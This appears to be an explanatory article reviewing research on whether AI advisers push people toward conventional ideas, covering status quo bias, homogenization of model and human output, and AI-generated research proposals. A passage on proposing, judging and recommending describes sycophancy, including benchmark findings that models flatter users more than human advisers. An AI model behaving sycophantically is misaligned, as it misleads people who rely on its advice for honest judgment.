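# Do AI advisers steer people away from novel, untested or unconventional ideas?

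## What does it mean to steer someone away from a new idea?

A language model is an AI system that developers train first to predict text and then to answer requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them for facts and also for advice, such as which research project to start, which business plan to back or which policy to support. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have begun to study whether this advice leans toward what is already common, and whether it leads people to drop ideas they would otherwise have tried.

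Suppose a founder who has written scheduling software for dentists describes two pricing plans to a language model and asks which to choose. One is a monthly subscription, which nearly every competitor uses. Under the other, which no company in that market has tried, a clinic pays only when the software fills an appointment that would have stood empty. The model recommends the subscription.

That answer alone does not show that the model steered anyone. The subscription may be the better plan, or the founder may have been about to pick it anyway. It is also unclear in what sense the rejected plan was new.

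### Five properties of an idea

A novel idea differs from what people have proposed or done before, while an untested idea has little or no evidence yet on whether it works. The founder's second plan is only mildly novel, since lawyers have worked for contingency fees for generations, but it is untested, at least for dental software. Novelty and lack of evidence often go together, but not always. The first mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 were a novel kind of product when regulators authorized them in December 2020, but trials with tens of thousands of volunteers had already tested them. A herbal remedy that a village has used for three centuries may never have had a trial.

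An unconventional idea is one that few people in the relevant group hold or choose, whether or not it is new. The Dvorak keyboard, for example, dates from the 1930s, but almost nobody types on it. Whether an idea is unconventional also depends on the group, as payment by result is ordinary among injury lawyers but unusual among software vendors. In CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, the computational social scientist Sandra Matz worries that AI tends to "play it safe within a user's preferences" and so nudges people toward conventional choices. Her worry also applies to choices that involve no new idea, since someone could lose a taste for an obscure kind of film.

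An idea is contrary to the status quo if it means changing the present arrangement. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, mention a colleague who ate ham and cheese on rye at the same diner every working day for 26 years, and then one day ordered chicken salad. His order was contrary to the status quo, but it was not novel, untested or unconventional. Researchers can isolate this property by varying which option is already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one pair of prompts in which the user poses as a politician's aide. In the first, the aide asks if wind farms should have to stop their turbines while birds migrate, and the chatbot advises against it. In the second, the stoppage is already policy and the aide asks about repealing it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

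An unfashionable idea currently attracts little attention or prestige, even if many people rely on it. Banks still run core systems in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. COBOL is conventional, thoroughly tested and the status quo in banking, but few young programmers want to learn it. An untested idea can also be fashionable. If investors are excited this year about charging by result, the founder's second plan is both, and a model trained on a lot of recent business news might well recommend it.

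So a finding about one of these properties does not carry over to the others. A model that defends existing policies might still rate a novel research proposal highly.

### Status quo bias

Of the five, status quo bias has the longest experimental history. It is a preference for the present arrangement beyond what its merits justify, and the hard part of measuring it is judging how much preference those merits do justify.

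Samuelson and Zeckhauser, two economists, gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA. Each question had several versions, and each student saw only one of them. In the neutral version of one question, the student has inherited a large sum of money and chooses among four investments. In another version, a significant portion of the inheritance is already in one of the four, and switching costs almost nothing. If describing an investment as already held made no difference, about the same share of students would have chosen each investment in every version.

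It did make a difference. Pooling their questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted two lines:

- share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × its neutral share
- share choosing it when something else is the status quo = 0.83 × its neutral share

An option that half the students would choose in a neutral setting is therefore chosen by about 59% when it is the status quo and 41% when it is the alternative. Unpopular options gain the most from being the status quo. An option that 10% would choose in a neutral setting rises to about 25%, while one that 80% would choose rises only to about 83%.

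Sticking with the status quo can be sensible. Switching often costs money, looking into alternatives takes time, and an existing choice may have been made for good reasons that everyone has forgotten. The questionnaire removed most of these considerations, though Samuelson and Zeckhauser concede that a student could reasonably assume an existing budget had been set for a reason. They also looked at real decisions by Harvard employees. Among those aged 52 to 61, half of those who had enrolled in a health plan before 1980 held the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with about a quarter of new enrollees. The new enrollees serve as the neutral group because they had no earlier choice to stick with.

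The result has held up fairly well. Xiao, Lam and colleagues (*Revisiting status quo bias*, 2021) reran four of the original scenarios online with two samples of just over 300 Americans each. They found strong support for the bias in the three scenarios about budgets, investments and academic jobs, but no substantial effect in the fourth, about car color.

### Proposing, judging and recommending

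The founder could ask a model to propose ways of charging, judge an existing plan, or recommend one plan over another. There are good reasons to expect the model's lean toward or away from new ideas to differ among these three jobs.

When a model proposes ideas, it may leave out the unusual ones. Payment by result may never appear on the list, and the founder will not notice its absence. When a model judges an unusual idea, it doesn't have to come up with the idea itself, but other distortions matter, above all sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users more than the merits warrant. When a model recommends, it has to choose, and the risk of failure and the wording of the options can affect its choice. The same model could list only standard plans, praise an eccentric plan when the founder submits it, and then recommend the subscription.

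*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) provides some direct evidence that the form of a request matters. The study put the same questions to six models in several forms, including one in which somebody else faces the decision and one in which the user does. In both, the prompt states which way the user leans. When the user was the one seeking advice, all six models shifted, by very different amounts, toward what the study calls conviction, where a model asserts its own position regardless of the request. The opposite pole is compliance, where it adopts the user's view. On public policy, the models ranged from near-total compliance through conviction to abstention. The study measures whose opinion prevails and not whether that opinion is conventional, but it is a good reason not to infer a model's advice from its answers to a survey.

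### What counts as evidence of steering

To show that a model steers people away from new ideas, researchers need to find that its advice leans against them, compare that lean with a baseline, and observe a change in what people do.

An adviser steers someone away from a new idea only if it favors the familiar option more than the merits justify. One way to check is to swap which option is labeled the status quo, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser did. For example, a tester could tell the model that the founder already charges by result and see whether it now defends that plan.

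Measuring an AI adviser's influence requires a comparison group. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run at the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people. Most had a 20-minute conversation about their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of them reported having followed its advice. In the control group, which had chatted with the model about hobbies, 59.5% also reported following its advice. The difference of 16 percentage points is a much better guide to what the advice sessions added, though it still relies on people's own reports.

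Which comparison to use depends on what the person would have done otherwise.

- **No advice** shows the total effect of asking a model.
- **A web search** shows what the founder would have found by looking around. An analysis of 27 AI systems, as ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) reports, found that even the most diverse of them trailed a web search by nearly 19% in the range of claims it offered. The two also differ in format. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), which covers seven experiments with 10,462 participants, supports the view that people learn less deeply from a ready-made summary than from links they must work through, even when the core facts are the same. A difference in what people do next could come from that alone.
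- **A human adviser** is often the realistic alternative, and human advisers have leans of their own. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that 17 observers saw Uranus and dismissed it over the 90 years before astronomers recognized it as a planet, because everyone knew there were no planets out there.

Comparing the model with a human adviser can reverse the conclusion. If the founder would otherwise have asked a very cautious accountant, a model with a mild lean toward subscriptions might leave the founder more willing to try the other plan. Models can also differ from human advisers in sycophancy. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a benchmark on which several models gave more sycophantic advice than a crowd of people did.

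Finally, an adviser steers someone only if that person acts differently as a result. People do seem open to influence from AI. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, yet language models persuaded them just as much in everyday moral dilemmas. Still, a study that records only a model's answers can show a lean in its advice, but not whether that advice changes what people do.

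### How a language model produces its advice

Developers build a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, often using scores from a reward model, a separate model that learns from human preferences to score answers.

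To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. Many recent models also work through a problem before they answer. *Building factorial prompt matrices using query targets and configurable factor classes* describes a "reasoning effort" setting that controls how much computation goes into that step.

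A model draws its answers at random, but some answers are more likely than others. Suppose that, when founders ask how to charge for dental software, a model suggests a subscription 60% of the time, a one-off license 25%, a free version with paid extras 10%, and payment by results 5%. Two founders who ask separately will get the same suggestion about 44% of the time (0.6² + 0.25² + 0.1² + 0.05²). A setting called temperature (T) changes the odds, in effect by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. Real systems do this token by token, but applying it to whole answers shows the effect. At T = 0.5, the subscription's share grows to 83% and payment by results falls below 1%, while at T = 2 their shares are about 43% and 12%. Training can also push models toward typical answers, partly because human raters tend to prefer familiar-sounding text.

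Researchers call a question or an answer in-distribution if it resembles the training data, and models generally perform best there. An idea can be out of distribution without being novel, because the training data don't cover everything people do. For example, a pricing method that spread through an industry after the data were collected is common in practice but unfamiliar to the model. A model can also combine familiar parts into something nobody has proposed, so training on existing text does not by itself rule out new ideas.

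### How researchers measure the lean

**Expert ratings** are the most direct measure. People who know the field score each idea, usually for novelty, usefulness or feasibility, ideally without knowing who or what produced it. Some studies use a language model as the rater, which is cheaper but introduces its own biases. Satla and Nagaraj (2026) found in *Labels, Sources and Routes* that models scored the same text slightly higher, by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale, when the prompt attributed it to the model itself rather than to another model.

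**Semantic distance** measures how different two texts are in meaning. Software converts each text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, and computes one minus the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. Texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 0. The average distance over all pairs of texts in a group measures the group's variety. It doesn't measure quality, since nonsense is also far from everything else. The result also depends on which texts are paired. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that people who had discussed a dilemma with a chatbot later wrote advice that echoed their own chatbot's words, and that the sentences within each piece became closer in meaning. The paper detected no convergence between different people's advice, so a model can influence individuals without making them more alike.

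**The popularity of the chosen option** is a useful measure for recommendations. Researchers compare how often a model picks an option with how often people do. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that chatbots recommended electric cars less often than buyers in the same country were already choosing them. The layout of the question can distort this measure. Satla and Nagaraj gave 59 model versions choices in which any option was acceptable, and found uneven choices in 743 of 1,053 tests. The models chose the first option more often than expected in 265 of 711 comparisons. Samuelson and Zeckhauser always listed the status quo first and found no effect of order among their students, but a study that uses their design with a language model would need to check for one again.

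**Cohen's d** is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups (the pooled standard deviation). By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average member of the higher-scoring group scores higher than about 69% of the other group.

These measures can give opposite results, as in this invented example. Ten people each write down one idea for bringing teenagers into a town library, and experts score the ideas out of ten. The ideas are all different and score 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 9. Ten other people do the same with a language model's help. Four propose a gaming night (scored 7), three a homework club (5), two a poster campaign (5) and one later opening hours (7).

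| | Ten unaided people | Ten aided people |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 5 | 6 |
| Distinct ideas | 10 | 4 |
| Pairs of people with the same idea | 0 of 45 | 10 of 45 |
| Highest rating | 9 | 7 |

The pooled standard deviation is about 1.6, so d is about 0.63, a respectable gain. Someone who reads a single entry from each group will usually prefer the aided one. But the library, which receives all the entries, gets four different ideas instead of ten. Researchers call this loss of variety between people's ideas homogenization, and an average rating cannot reveal it. In this example the aided group also happens to lack the idea that scored 9, but the best idea could just as well have been among its four.

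The table also doesn't show whom the model steered, because comparing the two groups can't show what each aided participant would have written alone. Someone who proposed a homework club after asking the model is better off if they would otherwise have written the idea that scored 2, but not if they would have come up with the one that scored 9.

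## Does AI make people's ideas more alike?

In the invented library example, variety fell because a model gave several people the same suggestion. Real models also repeat themselves like this, and models from different companies often give similar answers. People who use the models tend to produce more similar work too, though this effect is much smaller than the similarity among the models.

### How similar are the models' answers?

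The best-known evidence on the models comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected 26,070 open-ended queries (requests with many acceptable answers) from a public record of real conversations with chatbots. Most asked for creative writing, and about 15% involved brainstorming. To measure similarity, they put 100 of the queries to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail, including GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered each query 50 times, at a temperature of 1.

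They scored each pair of answers by cosine similarity, which is one minus the semantic distance, so a score near 1 means the two answers have nearly the same meaning. When a single model answered the same query repeatedly, the average score exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average scores for answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers from different models shared exact wording. When asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model produced an identical nine-word motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because they are closely related.

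A score of 0.8 needs a baseline to be meaningful. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated queries score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this baseline is far too low, because any two sensible answers to the same question will share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. They examined pairs of the original answers that responded to the same query with different ideas. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8.

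A good part of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it. Answers from the same model passed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

When the 25 models wrote metaphors about time, Jiang and colleagues saw two groups of answers on a plot, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". For their critique, Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of the answers they obtained from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. Of fresh answers from 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80.5% used a river. Most answers therefore belonged to one very large group, with a scattering of rarer ideas outside it. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer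 and colleagues tried, so this example exaggerates how uniform the models' answers usually are.

Even 90% would not prove that models are narrower than people, because people have long compared time to a river too. Neither paper has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers, but left out the submissions because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

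Jiang and colleagues also tested systems that score answers, including reward models, against the ratings of 25 people for each of 750 answers. The automatic scores tracked the average human rating less closely when the answers were about equally good or when the raters disagreed. A reward model that scored equally good answers more or less at random would give the same result, so this doesn't show that reward models prefer the most common answers, though later work, including *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), sometimes cites it as showing that. Some weakening is also expected whenever answers differ little in quality, because the scores have less variation to track. Whether reward models do favor typical text depends on other evidence, which belongs with the question of training.

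### Are people any more varied?

Wenger and Kenett supplied the missing human comparison by giving three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. Their study appeared in PNAS Nexus as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), but the figures here come from the preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025). In the alternate uses task, respondents list creative uses for an everyday object such as a fork. In the divergent association task, they name ten words that are as unrelated as possible. In forward flow, they start from a given word and keep writing the next word that comes to mind, and a higher score means that the words range more widely in meaning.

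Scored individually, the models did slightly better than people for originality on alternate uses and clearly better on unrelated words, while people did better on forward flow. The results were different when Wenger and Kenett compared the respondents with one another. For this comparison they used seven models, one from each developer, so that similarities between models from the same developer would not inflate the result.

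On the alternate uses test, the average semantic distance was 0.74 between two people's lists and 0.46 between two models' lists, a Cohen's d of 2.2. If the distances followed a bell curve, almost 99% of pairs of people would be further apart than the average pair of models. Cohen's d was 2.0 and 1.4 on the other two tests.

Part of this gap arises because Wenger and Kenett joined each respondent's list into one text before measuring, and lists that share many words will look close even if some of the uses differ. When they kept only the one-word uses, the distances were 0.85 for people and 0.71 for models, which halves d to 1.1, still a large difference. The models in the main test date from around 2024, and the human answers came from an online platform where some participants may have used a chatbot. Wenger and Kenett compared these answers with older human data collected in person, mostly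 before chatbots were common, and found broadly similar variety.

They also compared five versions of Meta's Llama model and found an average distance of 0.44, almost the same as between models from unrelated companies. Someone who asks a second company's chatbot for a fresh view may therefore get little more variety than from another version of the first chatbot.

Parikh counted identical answers instead of measuring semantic distance. He gave 105 models 96 prompts, eight times each, asking for one-word answers such as the name of a tree, a tool or a vegetable. The models include some as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so this is by far the most current evidence. When asked for a tree, the models said "oak" 95% of the time, and when asked for a tool, they said "hammer" 95% of the time. When told only to pick a word, they said "serendipity" in 46% of answers.

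Psychologists had already published data on people's first answers for 20 of the categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. For example, only 31% of people named oak as their first tree. Because each model answered several times, Parikh also gave each model a single vote and compared the full distributions in 14 categories. The models' votes were about as spread out as an even split among 2.2 answers, compared with 8.9 for people.

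The comparison is imperfect because the people were American undergraduates in about 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave just one. A more diverse group of people would probably have given even more varied answers. People were much more uniform than the models in one category. When asked for a country, 66% of people named the United States, while the models spread their answers across Japan, France, Canada and others.

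Parikh compared how often each of the models' answers appears in text. The models' top answer was also the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" appears in text more often than "carrot", but it made up just 4 of 828 answers when the models had to name a vegetable. The top answer seems to be closer to a textbook example of its category.

The models' second choices are also similar. When they name a condiment other than ketchup, it is mustard 91% of the time. In an earlier round with 44 models, Parikh asked for an unusual fruit, and 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. So a person who asks for something unconventional can get an answer that is unusual among people but common among chatbots. The founder from the earlier example might ask for an unusual way to charge dentists and get the same suggestion as rivals who ask the same question.

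### Are newer models more alike?

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They divided the models into nine periods by release date and measured the distance between answers from different companies within each period. On alternate uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 queries from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Some companies release far more models than others, so they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each period. The trend was downward every time.

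Parikh's results are less clear. He scored each model by how unlikely the other models were to give the same answers. Across six major developers, newer releases gave more typical answers, but when he compared models of similar size, the overall trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more typical over successive releases. Claude did too until its fifth generation, when several releases moved back toward less common answers.

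The two studies measure different things, so both could be right. Patel and colleagues compare whole lists of uses, which could grow more similar because newer models share a style or write lists of similar length, and they did not control for length. Parikh's one-word answers avoid the problem of shared style, but they leave less room for similarity to grow when nearly every model already answers "oak". Neither study shows that newer models have become much more varied. Similarly, Schaeffer and colleagues found that their mostly newer models repeated themselves about as much as the original ones had.

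### What happens to people who use AI?

A person can reject a model's suggestion, change it, or develop it into an idea the model would not have produced. The similarity among models therefore doesn't necessarily mean that their users' ideas will be similar.

Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024) describes an experiment that much of the later work builds on. In it, 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then judged the stories. Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas scored about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than unaided stories. Usefulness covered qualities such as suitability for publication.

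The gains went mainly to the less creative writers. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains that Doshi and Hauser had identified these writers beforehand with the unrelated-words test. But the aided stories were also more alike. Among writers who could get one idea from the AI, the stories were 10.7% more similar to each other than the unaided stories were.

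*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 61 effects from 19 studies that compared people using AI with people working without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at d = 0.33. If similarity follows a bell curve, the average piece of work made with AI would be more similar to other people's than about 63% of work made without it. The effect remained when the analysis was changed, and journals' tendency to publish positive results did not explain it.

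*Generative AI and Creativity*, an earlier meta-analysis by Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), found a much larger loss of diversity, about 0.86. It covers 28 studies and 8,214 participants, but only a few of the studies measured diversity, so the newer, smaller figure is the better guide.

How much people's ideas converged varied with the kind of task. De Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the experiments into four groups: open-ended tests (such as alternate uses), idea generation for a defined problem, writing, and visual art. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people converged most when they were solving a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. There was no strong evidence of differences among the other three groups.

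This differs from tests on models alone, where Wenger and Kenett found the largest gap on the open-ended alternate uses task. One plausible explanation is that people rely more on a model's suggestions when an idea has to work. If so, the average effect may understate the effect on people who ask for advice, because a founder's pricing problem or a council's half-empty library is much more like the public transport task than the paperclip task.

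Some of the pooled studies went outside the laboratory and compared essays and artworks published before and after AI tools became common. They also found a small loss of variety. This is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would give, because other things changed in those years too, and de Rooij and Biskjaer had only a few such studies. A few other studies gave people a new task after they had stopped using AI, and their ideas still tended to be more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer treat that finding as preliminary. If it holds up, comparing what people write with and without a chatbot would miss part of the effect, because earlier use may still influence the people writing without one.

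### Compared with what?

Most of these experiments compare people who use AI with people who work alone. The answer can change if the alternative is hearing from other people.

*Creative or Uncreative Partner* compares 68 pairs of people working together on creative tasks with 72 people who each worked with GPT-4o. It reports that the pairs with AI did no better than the human pairs on originality or diversity. Their apparent advantage came mainly from GPT-4o's longer answers. People's own contributions were also less creative when their partner was GPT-4o, and the human pairs improved more as they went on. Someone who would otherwise discuss a problem with a colleague may therefore be worse off using a chatbot instead, even if the chatbot would help someone working alone.

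By contrast, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI ideas affect the creativity, diversity, and evolution of human ideas*, found that showing people many AI examples made the pool of ideas more varied than showing them none. More than 800 people from over 40 countries looked at examples of unusual uses for an object and then added their own. In one condition, all the examples came from earlier participants. In others, a few or many came from ChatGPT. The new ideas then served as examples for later participants in the same condition, so any effect could build up over time, as it might in a real community. Many AI examples did not make the individual ideas more creative, and a few AI examples did not increase variety.

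This result may differ from Doshi and Hauser's because the two studies used different comparison groups. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers saw no ideas, while everyone in the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues saw examples. Participants in the latter experiment also didn't ask ChatGPT for help with their own answers. A group that sees only its own earlier ideas can get stuck on them, and ChatGPT may have helped by introducing new ones. If this explanation is right, a model could widen the range of ideas in a close-knit group whose members think alike, but narrow it among people who would have thought independently.

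### Ideas and wording

AI can make work more alike by supplying similar ideas or by expressing different ideas in similar words. Only the first bears directly on whether people give up unusual ideas. Dong and Yakura (2026) separated the two effects in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*.

In March 2026 they recruited 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers. Each writer completed four sentences of the form "It feels like ..., because ...", describing experiences such as sitting through the most boring class they had ever had. One group worked alone. A second group first received five complete suggestions from GPT-4o, which they could use, change or ignore. The third group had to write their own comparison, and GPT-4o then offered five ways of explaining it.

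Dong and Yakura left out the explanations and measured how close each comparison was to the average of all the others in its pool. Higher numbers mean less variety.

| | Native English writers | Non-native writers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI supplied the ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI refined the writer's own idea | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Ideas from GPT-4o made the comparisons more alike in both groups. When GPT-4o only helped with the explanation, native writers' comparisons stayed about as varied as those of people who worked alone.

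Without AI, the non-native writers, who spoke 34 other languages, produced more varied comparisons than native writers did. Their lead was 0.024 without AI and 0.006 when GPT-4o supplied the ideas. Dong and Yakura say AI erased the advantage, but a direct test of whether the lead shrank was inconclusive (p = 0.28). It is still reasonable to worry that people with the most unusual starting points lose the most variety when they use AI, and a larger experiment could settle the question.

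The result for refinement changed when Dong and Yakura measured each comparison together with its explanation. By this measure, the work of writers who had come up with their own ideas was also more alike than the work of writers without AI, by 0.046, compared with 0.028 for writers who had received ideas. The ideas themselves were the same as before, but GPT-4o had helped to explain them, and its explanations had a common style.

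The same set of texts can therefore count as varied or uniform, depending on whether a researcher measures the ideas or the wording. Published writing combines the two, so if essays became more alike after 2022, students may have had fewer ideas, or they may have had the same ideas as before and let a chatbot tidy the prose.

The experiment also shows how much variety people add when they use a model. Dong and Yakura had three models play the part of each writer, using details such as the person's age, education and first language. Every set of simulated answers was less varied than every human set. In the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to human variety, with a similarity of about 0.56, while GPT-4o mini reached 0.70. Even native writers who had received GPT-4o's ideas scored 0.457. The comparison is rough because the simulated writers did not use GPT-4o itself, but it fits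 the gap between the very large differences that Wenger and Kenett found among models and the modest average effect on people.

Individual writers could still benefit from taking the ideas. When 351 other people rated the results on scales from 0 to 100, native speakers who had received ideas scored almost 5 points higher for novelty and surprise than those who had worked alone. The gain was about 7.5 points near the bottom of the range and 4.5 near the top. Dong and Yakura conclude that AI improved the weakest work but not the best. That fits the non-native writers, who gained in novelty only at the bottom, but the native speakers' better work improved too. Native speakers therefore face a trade-off between individual gains and group variety.

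### Did anyone give up an idea?

None of this proves that AI led anyone to abandon an idea. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, and in the group that received ideas in Dong and Yakura's, the suggestions were available before the writers had settled on an idea. As in the library example, nobody knows what each person would have written without them. The writers whose own ideas GPT-4o refined had to keep those ideas, so that part of the experiment could not show them abandoning their ideas either.

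AI suggestions could have affected individual writers in different ways. One writer might have had nothing to say about a boring class and used a suggestion. Another might have replaced one ordinary comparison with another. A third might have had a strange and promising idea but dropped it after seeing five fluent alternatives. All three cases can make the pool more alike, but only in the third did AI steer someone away from an unconventional idea. The larger gains among weaker writers suggest that the first case was common. The third could still have happened, because the average can rise even if a few writers do worse, and those few might be the ones with the most original ideas.

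AI suggestions may also cause what psychologists call fixation, in which seeing an example makes it harder to think of anything unlike it. De Rooij and Biskjaer compare their findings to this effect. A writer who became fixated on a suggestion would never think of the strange idea, so they would have nothing to drop and wouldn't feel they had lost anything.

Researchers could distinguish steering from fixation by asking people to write down their own ideas, then showing suggestions to a randomly chosen half and comparing which ideas each half keeps. If the people who saw suggestions dropped their unusual ideas more often, that would be evidence of steering. If people kept the unusual ideas they had already written down, but came up with fewer when they saw suggestions first, fixation would be the better explanation. Dong and Yakura cite earlier work in which bringing in a model after people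 had thought for themselves preserved more original ideas than starting with it. Fixation would produce that result, but so would people putting in less effort when they start with a chatbot.

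## Does AI draw scientists toward established topics?

Scientists now use language models to find research ideas and draft grant proposals. A scientist who takes a model's suggestion for a project may spend years on it, often with public money, whereas someone in a writing experiment who uses a chatbot's comparison instead of their own loses very little. The models' ideas fall into a few repeated patterns, and grant proposals with more signs of AI writing are slightly more similar to work that funders already support. The evidence does not show that AI made any particular scientist drop an unusual project.

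### Are AI research ideas less original than human ones?

An early study suggested that AI could draw scientists away from established topics. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto ran a blind comparison of research ideas written by experts and by a system built on a language model. More than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text, took part. Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

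Those reviewers were judging ideas on paper. For a follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 experts to carry out randomly assigned ideas from both sources, and then compared the review scores from before and after. The AI ideas lost more on every measure, according to the figures in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*:

| Rating | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
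|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone ran the experiments, reviewers rated the expected effectiveness of the AI ideas at 6.00 and the human ideas at 4.83. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewers have to guess from a proposal whether an idea will work, and they apparently overestimated the AI ideas. The AI ideas lost their lead in the follow-up, but it didn't show that they were more conventional than the human ideas.

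Ratings of single ideas can't measure repetition, so Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared whole sets of ideas. They started from 11,683 papers published at three machine-learning conferences or in Nature Communications. For each paper, a language model extracted the main idea and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed an idea of their own. GPT-5.4-mini then sorted all the human and AI ideas into seven categories by the reason for doing the research, and into another seven by the type of contribution.

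A need to connect separate lines of work was the starting point for 12.1% of the human ideas and for 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas. Chen and colleagues summarize the spread with normalized entropy, which is 0 if every idea falls into one category and 1 if the ideas are spread evenly over all seven. When sorted by the reason behind them, the human ideas scored 0.93 and the models' ideas scored 0.55 to 0.76. The gap was smaller when the ideas were sorted by method, with 0.92 for the human ideas and 0.72 to 0.88 for the models' ideas.

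GPT-5.4-mini summarized in one sentence each idea from people and from two of the models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The main verb was "integrate" for 34.2% of the AI ideas and 2.35% of the human ones, while "replace" was the main verb for 0.92% of the AI ideas and 9.13% of the human ones. For example, given five papers on flood forecasting, a model would tend to propose a framework that unites them, while a hydrologist might replace one bad assumption.

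Switching on extended reasoning made this worse. The share of Qwen3-8B's ideas that started from a need to connect things rose from 49.7% to 71.1%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's share rose from 52.2% to 59.1%. Giving the two models summaries of the full papers instead of the abstracts didn't bring them closer to the human pattern either.

Part of the difference may come from the task. The prompt told the models to look for gaps across the papers, which invites an answer that connects them, although Chen and colleagues saw the same preference with other prompts. The human researchers did not work from such a list. They could learn from failed experiments, colleagues and reviewers, and the comparison includes only their published ideas. Combining existing work can also lead to new discoveries. The study is therefore good evidence that models propose a narrow range of research, but much weaker evidence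 about whether any one proposal is stale.

### Do models propose what researchers go on to do?

If models followed the crowd, their proposals should look a lot like the papers that researchers are about to publish. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in four areas of computer science. They had AI agents (models that can search and take other actions over many steps) write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature up to the end of 2025, then compared the proposals with papers from the first eight months of 2026.

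The agents' proposals did not look much like the 2026 papers. Zhong and colleagues compared how closely the proposals matched the papers with how closely the papers matched one another. The proposals reached about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. The agents overlapped with researchers far more often on which problems were worth studying than on how to tackle them.

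A low score here means that the models' proposals differed from what researchers chose to do, which is nearly the opposite of being too conventional. But experts expected the proposals to be less successful than the human papers. Eleven reviewers scored 96 of each without being told which was which, and expected success averaged 50 out of 100 for the proposals and 71 for the papers. Proposals that resembled no 2026 paper scored lower (47) than those that resembled one (54).

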